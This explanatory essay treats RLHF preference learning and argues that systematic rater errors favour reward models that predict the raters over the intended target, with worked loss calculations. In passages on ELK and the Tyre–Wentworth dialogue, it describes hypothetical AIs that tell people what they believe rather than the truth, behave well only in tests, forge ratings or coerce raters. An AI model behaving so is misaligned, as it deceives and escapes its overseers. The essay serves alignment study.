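# Why systematic rater errors favour learning to model the rater over the intended target

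## What do preference labels teach a model, and what is a systematic error?

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so a company that builds a chatbot shows people, called raters, pairs of answers, asks which is better, and trains the chatbot to produce more of what they choose. The company wants good answers, but its data record only which answers the raters chose. This makes no difference when the raters are right. But some of their errors are systematic, meaning that they go in the same direction in recognisable kinds of case. A model can then fit the data better by predicting the raters' choices, mistakes included, than by tracking which answers are good. People in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have discussed this worry since at least 2021. It bears on the larger hope that a model trained on people's judgements might learn what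 they would want if they knew more, and not only what they happen to approve.

### From one comparison to a trained assistant

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model, which has learned to continue text, to answer questions. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The approach relies on people finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

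Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A is four sentences long, and answer B fills a page, with headings. A rater reads both and picks a point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Scales vary (some have five points, others have eight and no tie), but developers commonly reduce the rating to a single bit before training. That bit is the preference label, which records that a rater judged one of the two answers to be better. It does not record the rater's reasons or show that the preferred answer was good, since, as Lambert notes, both answers may be wrong and the rater still has to choose.

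The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that puts out one number. It processes the question together with answer A and produces a score $r_A$, then does the same for B. The Bradley–Terry formula, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the rater chose A:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

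If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that the rater prefers A is 0.69. The probability depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.69. This means a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

Training then compares this probability with the rater's choice using the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. The loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.31. The loss is larger when the model is confident and wrong. If it had given A a probability of 0.99 and the rater chose B, the loss would be 4.6.

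Gradient descent trains the reward model by adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine its scores. For each weight, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A label favouring A therefore raises A's score and lowers B's, and the scores of similar answers move with them. Developers usually go through the dataset only once, because further passes tend to make the model memorise its examples.

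*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, here the rater's choice. The loss has no term for the quality of the answers, so quality affects training only by influencing which answers raters choose.

Once trained, the reward model replaces the raters as the grader, which scores answers during training. The assistant answers a large set of questions, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to look at these answers, so any fault in the reward model directly affects the assistant's training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that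 the reward model learns from what people approve of, without access to a true rating of what is desirable, and that the assistant can exploit the gap between the two.

Language models now supply many of the preference labels alongside human raters, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer directly. Companies do not disclose how much they use each source, though according to Lambert the leading ones still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

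### Two functions that fit the same labels

A reward model computes a function that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. A finite set of labels never determines which function that should be, and two candidates matter most here. The intended function, which the developers hope for, scores answers by how good they are. The rater function scores answers by how raters would judge them, mistakes included. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes much the same distinction for a model that answers questions about a scene on camera. One version of the model reports what a human viewer should believe, and the other reports what the viewer would believe after watching the footage.

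Suppose raters are good at checking everyday facts but cannot follow tax law, and they choose the longer answer when they don't understand the subject. Four comparisons show where the two functions differ.

| Comparison | Higher score under the intended function | Higher score under the rater function | Rater's label | Which function fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia: A gives Canberra, B gives Sydney | A | A | A | Both |
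| Request for a two-line thank-you note: A is the note, B is a page on etiquette | A | A | A | Both |
| Tax question: A is long and correct, B is short and wrong | A | A | A | Both |
| Tax question: A is short and correct, B is long and wrong | A | B | B | Rater function only |

In the first three rows the rater is right, although in the third only by luck, so the labels do not distinguish the two functions, and collecting more comparisons of these three kinds would not help. In the fourth row the rater is wrong, and the intended function has the higher loss. The total difference in loss over a dataset depends on how often such cases occur and how reliably raters get them wrong.

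Both names describe a network's scores, not how it computes them. A network whose scores match the rater function might contain something like an explicit model of people, or it might have learned many small regularities that together produce the same scores. Many other functions also fit all four rows.

### Random errors, systematic errors and taste

If the rater in the fourth row had only clicked the wrong button, the error would matter little. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) draws the usual distinction between random errors, which vary unpredictably from item to item and do not push the labels in any particular direction, and systematic errors, which depart from the truth consistently and predictably.

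Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling the way survey researchers treat a questionnaire, as a measurement with several sources of error. They model each label as the sum of the true label, the item's difficulty, the rater's lasting tendencies and momentary noise. In one example, a rater correctly judges whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then gets it wrong the next time because of tiredness or distraction. This error is random because it can't be predicted from the statement. In another example, a rater makes a systematic error because they lack medical knowledge, and both times they mark as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures.

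Real raters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Some of the switches may have been changes of mind rather than mistakes, but a reward model cannot predict either.

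Whether a reward model can predict an error also depends on its inputs. A standard reward model receives the question and the answers but not the rater's identity. If most raters hold the mistaken view about vitamin D, the model can predict the error from the text alone, but if only one in fifty does, the resulting labels look like noise. The errors that matter for training are therefore mostly the shared ones. Casper and colleagues suggest that some may arise when raters have to pick text that satisfies certain constraints, because the raters may drift towards evasive or empty answers, possibly together. Lambert lists other known biases, including preferences for longer answers, certain formatting, appealing openings, and answers that flatter the user or agree with the user's opinions.

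Adding raters reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose five raters each get a comparison right 80% of the time and err independently. Their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. If all the raters share the misconception about vitamin D, the majority is wrong on that question every time, however many raters vote. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that pooling can be trusted only if raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Under those conditions, disagreement is mostly random error. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions, but questions of value often do not.

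Differences of taste are not errors. In another example from Chew and colleagues, one rater finds the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another does not. Each gives the same answer twice and stands by it on review. A reward model that must give the remark a single score will misrepresent at least one rater's view.

Disagreement caused by an ambiguous question can easily be mistaken for a difference in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical enough to act on. These raters will regularly disagree, but testing whether each one repeats the same choices won't reveal the problem, because each is consistent. The solution is to clarify the question rather than build a separate model of each rater's taste. Other labels record no preference at all, as when a rater has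 to rate a routine greeting and simply picks something. If the order of the answers or their surface wording influences that choice, a reward model can still learn the resulting pattern.

### Errors by what standard?

A label is an error only relative to some standard, and the choice of standard can change which labels count as errors. Chew and colleagues showed this using a dataset in which four people judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, and explained their reasoning. Two months later the same people reviewed everybody's answers without knowing whose were whose. When the researchers counted a label as wrong if it departed from the consensus, the odds of error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on clear ones. When they counted a label as wrong only if the person who gave it later rejected it, the odds were about a third lower on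 the ambiguous items. The ninefold figure deserves some caution because the measure of ambiguity itself came from patterns in the labels, but the effect of ambiguity still changed sign between two analyses of the same data.

The standard is obvious for a question about the capital of Australia, but a developer has to choose one for medical advice, tone or political balance. It could be the facts as far as anyone knows them, the written guidelines for raters, or the developers' own judgement. Philosophers and welfare economists have long discussed another standard, which is what the person would prefer if better informed. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi separates a person's actual preferences, shown in choices and statements, from their informed preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He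 calls actual preferences mistaken when they conflict with informed ones. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he believes it is best, but B would do next to nothing. His informed preference is for medicine A, which would be best for him.

Idealised preferences are what people would prefer if they had more information, time and reflection. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) includes a version of this among the possible targets for an AI system, which would do what its user would want if "rational and informed". The paper argues against using people's actual choices because people make factual mistakes, some want to harm others, and those in poor circumstances often learn to want less than they deserve. More information would not obviously remove a desire to harm others, so idealised preferences are a contestable standard too.

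One workable way to separate error from taste is to count a preference as a mistake if it would disappear once the person knew the facts, and as the person's own if it would survive. Harsanyi applies this to patients with painful terminal illnesses. He presumes that most would choose to go on with strong painkillers, but Freud refused them because he would rather think clearly in pain than not think clearly at all. On Harsanyi's account, both choices can be informed, and the two kinds of patient need not agree.

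The drawback is that nobody can observe an idealised preference. Harsanyi calls informed preferences theoretical constructs, unlike actual preferences, which show in what people say and do. If Ron were a rater comparing an answer that recommended A with one that recommended B, the intended function would score the first higher, but the label in the dataset would favour the second.

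## How does the argument run, and who put it forward?

The argument needs four premises to get from one mistaken label like Ron's to a general claim about training, and each relies on an assumption that someone could reject.

1. A finite set of preference labels leaves many functions in the running, including the intended function and the rater function. This assumes a model flexible enough to compute either of them.
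2. Where raters are right, the two functions rank the answers in the same order, so those labels favour neither. This assumes a standard by which a judgement can be right, and it ignores how confident each function is.
3. Raters sometimes err in predictable ways. This assumes that such mistakes occur in the training data, that the question and the answers contain enough information to predict them, and that the model is capable of using it.
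4. Training favours whichever function predicts the labels better. This assumes enough data for a difference in fit to outweigh any other leaning of the training method, such as a leaning towards simple functions.

If all four hold, training favours the rater function over the intended function. But it might favour some other function over both, such as the intended function with a few simple mistakes added.

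An optimist will probably question the last premise, because gradient descent tends to find simple functions first. If the rule behind good answers is simple for a model that has already learned a great deal about language and people, the model might learn that rule and treat the raters' mistakes as noise. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, take this hope seriously but expect it to fail for some systematic errors. Their main example is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Agreeing with the user is also a simple rule, and learning it greatly reduces the loss where the feedback rewards agreement, so a tendency towards simple functions can favour the error too.

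### Why idealised preferences are the hardest case

A rater's idealised preferences differ from their actual judgements only where the rater would change their mind on reflection. In all other cases, the labels fit both equally well. Where the two differ, the labels record the rater's actual judgement.

Individual labels in these cases can still support either function. Suppose ten people compare the two answers about Ron's pneumonia. Seven share the mistake about medicine B and three don't, so seven labels support the rater function and three support the intended function. If only three people shared the mistake, the rater function would also rank medicine A first, and the comparison would no longer separate the two functions. The two functions rank the answers differently only where most of the labels are wrong, so the labels in those cases favour the rater function on average.

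Developers can correct a label about the capital of Australia by looking up the answer, but they cannot look up Ron's informed preference. An hour with a pharmacologist would probably bring his judgement closer to that preference, but his new label would still record a judgement, including any remaining mistakes. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano describes the general difficulty as finding a policy (a rule for choosing what to do or say) better than the one you are learning from.

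### Christiano's two policies

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described an early version of the problem in *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger*. In his example, one user puts a strawberry on a pedestal. A second user sees it, classifies it and presses a button, which produces the label. The developers want the machine to learn about strawberries, but it has to predict the button presses. According to Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky concluded that the best possible classifier of the labels "will always pass through User2", the second user.

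Christiano (2021), in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, set out the argument using a model that watches a few days of video and then answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People supply the training answers. Christiano distinguished two policies the model might learn, both of which use the same internal world model. The intended policy translates the contents of the world model into ordinary language. The instrumental policy uses the world model to predict which answer the labelling process would produce. If someone is about to blackmail Alice and the labellers would never notice, the intended policy mentions the blackmail and the instrumental policy leaves it out.

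Christiano gave two reasons to fear that training would produce the instrumental policy. One is that this policy may be simpler to describe. A model that can predict events involving people already contains a lot of information about how people think and talk. It needs only a short instruction for finding that information to answer as a labeller would, whereas answering honestly requires rules for translating its whole picture of the world into words. Christiano illustrated the difference with made-up numbers, measured in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice in a description. The model of the world takes a trillion bits under either policy, while the translation rules add 10,000 and the short instruction adds 1,000. A training method that favoured short descriptions would therefore produce the instrumental policy even if every label were correct.

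The other reason is that labellers make errors. The instrumental policy fits the labels by construction, while the intended policy disagrees with them whenever a labeller is wrong. With enough data, even a small advantage in fit outweighs a training method's preference for the intended policy. Christiano therefore expected that if developers kept collecting labels, sometimes made mistakes and did nothing special to handle them, the model would end up with the instrumental policy, however strongly the training method favoured the intended one.

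Christiano limited the argument to errors that the model can identify. Suppose a labeller counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden behind something else. If nothing in the model's input reveals that chair, both policies give the same wrong number and the bad label does no harm. The label favours the instrumental policy only if the model has detected the chair and can predict that the labeller will miss it.

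He was fairly hopeful about errors of this kind, because he saw many ways to keep a small number of bad labels from causing trouble. He had spent more time on the worry that training would go wrong even with perfect data. He did not know whether the whole problem was a core difficulty of alignment or a relatively unimportant special case.

The instrumental policy is slightly broader than the rater function. It predicts whatever labels end up in the training set, however they got there. If a hacker changed the labels in the database, the policy would predict the changed labels, while the rater function would still score answers by how raters would judge them. For ordinary mistakes, the two agree.

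One reader doubted that the distinction was clear. People set up the training, the reader argued, so any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer, and perhaps the only difference is between what people do say and what they would say if they were smarter and knew more. Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but replied that it is completely different from saying what a human would say, since humans can be mistaken or manipulated. His follow-up, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, moves some way towards the reader's version. In it, he describes an idealised person who draws exactly the right conclusions from what they observe. He hopes to train a model on something like that person's answers instead of a real person's approximation to them, although real people would still have to provide the labels.

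### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues built *Eliciting latent knowledge* around an AI that guards a diamond. The diamond sits in a vault with a camera and many mechanical parts that the AI can operate. The AI considers many sequences of actions, and a component called the predictor predicts what the camera would show after each one. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the AI carries out a sequence that leads to such footage.

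Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, and the footage would look just as it does when the diamond is safe. But the predictor has to account for the swap to predict that footage correctly, so the network must contain the information that the diamond is gone. The proposal is to add a second component, the reporter, which draws on the predictor and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough to label with confidence, hoping it will also answer honestly about scenes they cannot follow.

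At least two kinds of reporter could pass this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's internal information into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to infer what a person who saw them would conclude.

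The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two reporters' answers when the diamond is safe and when it is gone but the footage looks the same. Suppose the training data also include a quick swap that the labeller overlooks.

| Scene | Label for "still on the pedestal?" | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
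| Training: a thief visibly carries it off | No | No | No |
| Training: a quick swap that the labeller overlooks | Yes | Yes | No |
| After training: a swap that nobody could detect from the footage | None | Yes | No |

Because of the overlooked swap, the human simulator has a lower loss than the direct translator. After training, the human simulator also reports the undetectable fake as genuine. The people in charge then approve plans because the footage looks good, as they did at the start.

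Christiano and colleagues write that learning the direct translator in some sense requires data free of systematic errors, because the human simulator could gain an advantage by copying any such error. They still set errors aside for most of the report, because they saw several promising ways to reduce or tolerate them and thought that training might produce the human simulator even from perfect data. They also reasoned that a training method biased towards the direct translator would find it despite a few mistakes in the data. This is compatible with Christiano's earlier statement that a small advantage eventually wins, because a fixed bias can outweigh a fixed number of errors but not a number that keeps growing with the dataset.

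### Learning the ratings and maximising them

The next year, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, put the argument into a single paragraph, item 20. He describes raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A mistake that can be described in few words should be easy for a model to learn. He concludes that the best predictive explanation of people's answers is one that also predicts their mistakes, and he calls this a fact about the environment, not the optimiser. A better training algorithm would not change it, because an explanation that predicts the mistakes fits the labels better.

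In item 20, Yudkowsky also makes the much stronger claim that if an AI perfectly learned and perfectly maximised what human operators reward, that would kill them. The four premises are far from enough to support this. The AI would also need to have high ratings as its goal and enough power to pursue them in ways its operators never intended, and some of those ways would have to be deadly. Yudkowsky supplies part of this missing argument in item 18, where he notes that an AI can also get a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give it.

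Yudkowsky does not claim that training will reliably produce an AI with this goal. In item 16 he argues that training an AI hard on an exact loss function does not necessarily give it that function as a goal. His evidence is that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not explicitly pursue it. The claim in item 20 that the result would be lethal therefore depends on the AI having this goal, and someone can accept the claim about learning without accepting the one about lethality. For example, a reward model that copied raters' fondness for long answers would make a chatbot wordy, which is a minor harm.

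Yudkowsky is no more hopeful about aiming at idealised preferences directly. In item 24 he considers an AI that wants exactly what people would want under some suitable extrapolation of their wishes. He rules this out for a first attempt because he thinks the target is too complicated to teach.

Eli Tyre and John Wentworth's *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023) is a written dialogue about item 20. Tyre accepted that human ratings would be biased, but did not see why a reward model that was slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that "bias" is a misleading word for the problem. He argued that an approximation does no great harm if it is roughly right everywhere, but that in many situations human ratings are very far from what people want. In one of his examples, he might spend 95% of a day at a theme park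 waiting in line, but the lines would make up only about 30% of what he remembered. A rating given afterwards would miss most of the waiting, and an AI that planned outings to maximise such ratings would have little reason to shorten the lines.

Wentworth then distinguished having a concept from aiming at it. He expected a capable AI to form something like the human concept of happiness, even without labels, and also a concept of the process that produces the ratings. Whenever happiness and high ratings conflict in training, aiming at high ratings earns more reward, so he expected the AI to end up aiming at them.

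This step moves the argument from prediction to motivation, which requires a further assumption, because a reward model that predicts ratings does not plan anything. Wentworth had in mind an AI that makes plans to achieve one of its internal concepts, though he said he did not necessarily think this described the inside of real systems well.

If such an AI existed, its behaviour would depend on exactly what its concept of the rating process referred to. The concept might refer to what a person would say after looking at a few snapshots of the world, in which case the AI could arrange those scenes and do as it liked with everything else. It might refer to the physical raters, whom the AI could lock into mechanical suits that kept pressing the approval button. Or it might refer to the database of ratings, which the AI could fill with approvals. Only the first case involves maximising anything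 like the rater function, because forcing people's fingers onto a button or editing a database does not change how they would judge an answer. The other two therefore need a target closer to Christiano's instrumental policy, which predicts whatever ends up in the record.

Tyre objected that raters would punish this sort of behaviour if it turned up in training. Wentworth answered that an AI with an accurate picture of its own training would behave well in a simulated test, because the real raters outside the simulation would mark it down for attacking the simulated ones. Once it could reach the real raters, the same reasoning would lead it to put them in the suits. Tyre also suspected that simpler lessons learned early, before the AI could model the raters in detail, might survive. By the end he thought the argument gave a good guess about very advanced AI, but he expected things to turn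 out strange in ways he had not predicted.

### Raters who know everything

Near the end of the dialogue, Tyre considered a case in which the raters are omniscient and never make mistakes, so no label would separate what is good from what they rate as good. Wentworth agreed that, roughly speaking, the problem might go away, because training would no longer favour the ratings. But the labels would still not determine what the AI ends up wanting. It could want happy humans or ratings that indicate happy humans. If the two always go together in training, which one it wants would depend on something else, such as which is simpler.

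Tyre asked how the two could produce different behaviour if the raters are never wrong. Wentworth said the two would behave the same in training, but he expected them to generalise differently afterwards. For instance, an AI that wanted the ratings might start forging them once it had the chance.

Scott Alexander, a blogger, describes the same tie in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*. He writes that if the training answers contain no mistakes, the AI has no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they think is the truth, and might as well flip a coin. However, the two outcomes are unlikely to be equally probable, because training methods favour some functions over others. On Christiano's made-up numbers, a bias towards short descriptions would favour the instrumental policy by 9,000 bits.

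When feedback fits more than one goal, an agent can also learn a goal that nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent in a simulated world that received reward only for visiting a set of spheres in the correct order. During training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then gave it a partner that took a wrong route. The agent kept following, steering skilfully around obstacles while its reward became more and more negative. The feedback was correct throughout, but during training it fit both following the partner and visiting the spheres in order. The agent learned neither the researchers' goal nor a goal of getting high reward.

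Raters would not need to be omniscient just to remove the pressure from errors. Tyre asked whether it would be enough for them to know everything the AI knows, and Wentworth said maybe, though he thought other problems would remain. Christiano's hidden chair example suggests the same weaker condition, because a bad label matters only when the model has information that the labeller lacks or fails to use. On this view, the danger depends on the gap between the information the model has and the information the raters use. Mistakes that did no harm in training a weak model could therefore do harm in training a stronger one, even if the raters were just as careful.

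## How strongly do predictable errors count against the intended function?

The rater function fits the labels better than the intended function does. The size of this gap depends on how common the raters' predictable mistakes are, how reliably raters make them, and how much probability the intended function assigns to the right answer. The example below illustrates the gap with invented numbers.

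### One class of mistakes

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons. In 98,000 of them, raters choose the better answer 80% of the time, and nothing in the text predicts when they will err. The other 2,000 each pair a short correct answer to a tax question with a long wrong one. Raters choose the wrong answer in 80% of these.

Both functions give the better answer an 80% probability on the ordinary comparisons. On the tax questions, the intended function gives the wrong answer a 20% probability, while the rater function gives it 80%.

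With logarithms to base 2, the log loss comes out in bits, and one bit equals 0.69 of the units that natural logarithms give. A label costs 0.32 bits if the function gave it a probability of 80%, and 2.32 bits if the function gave it 20%. On a tax question, the rater function therefore has an expected loss of 0.72 bits and the intended function 1.92 bits. The gap is

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.2}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.8}=0.8\log_2 4-0.2\log_2 4=1.2$$

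bits per tax question, or 2,400 bits for all 2,000.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives this loss by finding the scores that make the whole set of labels most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the set is the product of their individual probabilities. Taking minus the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so losses add up across a dataset, and each extra bit of loss halves the probability of the labels. A gap of 2,400 bits means that the labels are $2^{2400}$ times as probable under the rater function. Chance variation in the raters' choices hardly matters here, since it would typically move the total by only about 70 bits.

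This gap would barely show up in the usual measures of a reward model. On average, the intended function agrees with 78.8% of all labels and the rater function with 80%, and their average losses are 0.746 and 0.722 bits. A developer who tested both on new labels from the same raters would conclude that the rater function was slightly better, even though it ranks the wrong answer first on every tax question.

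So a small difference in fit can go with a large difference in what the scores reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, a system that infers people's goals from their behaviour can have a very small error in its model of that behaviour and still make arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. The paper also identifies mild assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, and small errors did little harm in its tests with simulated biases and real human demonstrations.

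### Which way the labels push

Gradient descent responds to the slope of the loss. Suppose d is the wrong answer's score minus the right answer's score, and p is the probability the function assigned to the rater choosing the wrong answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the derivative of the loss with respect to d, in natural units, is p − 1 if the rater chose the wrong answer and p if the rater chose the right one.

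For the intended function, a label favouring the wrong answer gives a derivative of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and a label favouring the right answer gives 0.2. On the tax questions, 80% of labels favour the wrong answer, so the expected gradient is

$$0.8\times(-0.8)+0.2\times 0.2=-0.6$$

which is simply the function's probability minus the raters' rate, 0.2 − 0.8. The minus sign means that raising the wrong answer's relative score would lower the loss, and gradient descent therefore raises it. For the rater function, the corresponding derivatives are −0.2 and 0.8. Weighted by how often each label occurs, they cancel, so on average the labels leave the rater function where it is.

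Now suppose that raters pick the worse answer 20% of the time on all questions, including the tax questions, and that nothing predicts when. About 20,000 labels are then wrong, compared with 1,600 wrong labels on the tax questions in the original example. An intended function that assigns the better answer a probability of 80% in every comparison still has an expected gradient of zero. Its loss is 0.72 bits per comparison, the same as the rater function's, because no function can predict these errors.

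This depends on the intended function having the right level of confidence. If its confidence in every better answer were 99%, the expected gradient would lower that towards 80%, but the better answer would still score higher. Likewise, if raters chose the wrong answer on 40% of the tax questions, training would narrow the score difference without reversing it.

Within a real class of mistakes, raters get some pairs wrong more often than others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward combines these different error rates. They compared answers that agree with a user's false belief with answers that correct it, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any set of scores. For each pair they used the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of raters' choices for the agreeing answer to their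 choices for the correction. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing answers get a higher reward on average exactly when the average log-odds is positive.

The average log-odds can favour a different response from the one raters choose most often. Suppose a correction is compared with ten agreeing answers. Raters prefer each of nine to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, a grovelling one, only 1% of the time. Across the ten pairs, they choose agreement about 54% of the time, yet the average log-odds of choosing it is −0.09. The nine milder answers each score above the correction, but the tenth scores so far below it that the average reward for agreeing is lower than the correction's.

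### How much can lower confidence recover?

The intended function would have a lower loss if it were less confident. If it gave each answer to the tax questions a probability of 50%, its loss would be 1 bit per question, against 0.72 for the rater function, and the gap would shrink to about 0.28 bits per question, or 560 bits in all. But it would no longer rank the correct answer first, and the expected gradient would still be −0.3, so training on the labels would keep moving it towards the wrong answer.

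To lower its confidence only on these questions, the function would also have to recognise them, and a function that can do that has most of what it needs to copy the mistake. If it couldn't recognise them, it could only lower its confidence on every comparison. The best single confidence level is 78.8%, which recovers only 64 of the 2,400 bits.

### The general formula

Let $n$ be the number of comparisons and $\alpha$ the share that falls in the error class. Raters choose the worse answer there with probability $p$, and the function under test gives it probability $q$. Its expected extra loss compared with a function that matches the raters is

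$$n\,\alpha\left[p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes drawn from another. It is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. If raters make several kinds of mistake in separate classes, the contributions from each class add up.

| Raters choose the worse answer | Function gives it | Extra loss per comparison (bits) | Expected gradient |
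|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4.6 | −0.79 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.2 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.28 | −0.30 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.32 | −0.30 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Confidence in the right answer makes the extra loss much larger, as the 1% row shows. In the row where raters choose at random, an intended function that stays confident on questions they cannot judge loses 0.32 bits per question. Lowering its confidence removes all of this loss, but only part of the loss from a mistake that raters make 80% of the time.

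*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives the special case in which the two probabilities lie the same distance $\varepsilon$ on either side of one half. The gap is then $4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$ nats. In the tax example, $\varepsilon=0.3$ and the gap is 0.83 nats, or 1.2 bits. For small $\varepsilon$ the gap is close to $8\varepsilon^2$, so halving a mild bias cuts the evidence against the intended function to about a quarter, while halving the share of affected comparisons only halves it.

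Gaikwad instead uses the formula to bound how well a learner can distinguish two possible worlds whose labels are biased in opposite directions on a hard subset of cases. More labels make the two worlds easier to distinguish, but they do not favour the intended function.

The general formula compares a function with one that matches the raters exactly, but Bradley–Terry scores cannot always match them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that the Bradley–Terry model assumes anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. Their choices are predictable, but the best-fitting scores are equal for all three answers, so a standard reward model would learn only to predict 50% for every pair.

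### How large a head start can errors overcome?

So far, we have compared functions only by how well they fit the labels. Training may also favour the intended function before any labels are used, and Bayesian statistics represents this preference as a prior probability. One way to set the prior is to give a function that takes $k$ bits to describe a probability proportional to $2^{-k}$, so each extra bit halves it. The best explanation of the labels is then the function with the lowest sum of description length and loss.

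This is the minimum description length principle. Imagine that the developer has to send the labels to a colleague who already has the questions and answers. The developer first describes a function, then supplies whatever information the function failed to predict. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends the principle to neural networks. In its experiments on Pythia, a family of language models, estimates of a model's complexity closely tracked how far the researchers could compress it. Nobody has measured the description length of an intended function or a rater function in a real network, so the description lengths below are invented, as are the error rates.

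Suppose the rater function takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the intended function. The intended function loses 1.2 bits on each tax question, and 2% of comparisons are tax questions, so it loses an average of 0.024 bits per comparison. The rater function therefore overtakes it after about 42,000 comparisons (1,000 / 0.024), of which only about 830 are tax questions. In Christiano's made-up figures, the instrumental policy was shorter by 9,000 bits. If the intended function had that advantage instead, it would stay ahead for 375,000 comparisons.

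But a function can copy the raters' mistake without representing the raters. For example, it could be a target plus error rule, which combines the intended function with the rule "on tax questions, prefer the longer answer". Suppose the added rule takes 60 bits to describe. If it reproduces the whole mistake, the combined function does better than the intended function after 2,500 comparisons, about 50 of them tax questions. The rater function then never does as well as the combined function, because it fits no better and takes 940 more bits to describe.

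Suppose instead that the rule covers only 90% of the tax questions, and that the function with this rule behaves like the intended function on the rest. It still overtakes the intended function after about 2,800 comparisons. The rater function now fits better than the function with the rule by 0.0024 bits per comparison, so it makes up the 940 bits after about 390,000 comparisons. The totals below add the extra description length to the extra loss.

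| Comparisons | Intended function | Target plus error rule (90% of cases) | Rater function | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 62 | 1,000 | Intended function |
| 10,000 | 240 | 84 | 1,000 | Target plus error rule |
| 100,000 | 2,400 | 300 | 1,000 | Target plus error rule |
| 1,000,000 | 24,000 | 2,460 | 1,000 | Rater function |

Predictable errors favour a function that reproduces them, but that function need not be a full model of the rater. A full model becomes the better choice when raters make many unrelated kinds of mistake. Seventeen separate rules of 60 bits each would take 1,020 bits, slightly more than a rater function that covered all of them. The rater function would also do better on mistakes too rare to justify their own rule. A mistake that affected 10 comparisons in 100,000 would add 12 bits of loss, too little to justify a 60-bit rule, but a rater function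 that already predicted the mistake would avoid that loss without needing any more bits.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay about which goals training is likely to produce, describes a similar mixture. It predicts that intended motivations will often earn less than the maximum reward, but suggests they could survive alongside a less influential patchwork of unintended motivations that makes up the difference.

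### A small shift shared by many raters

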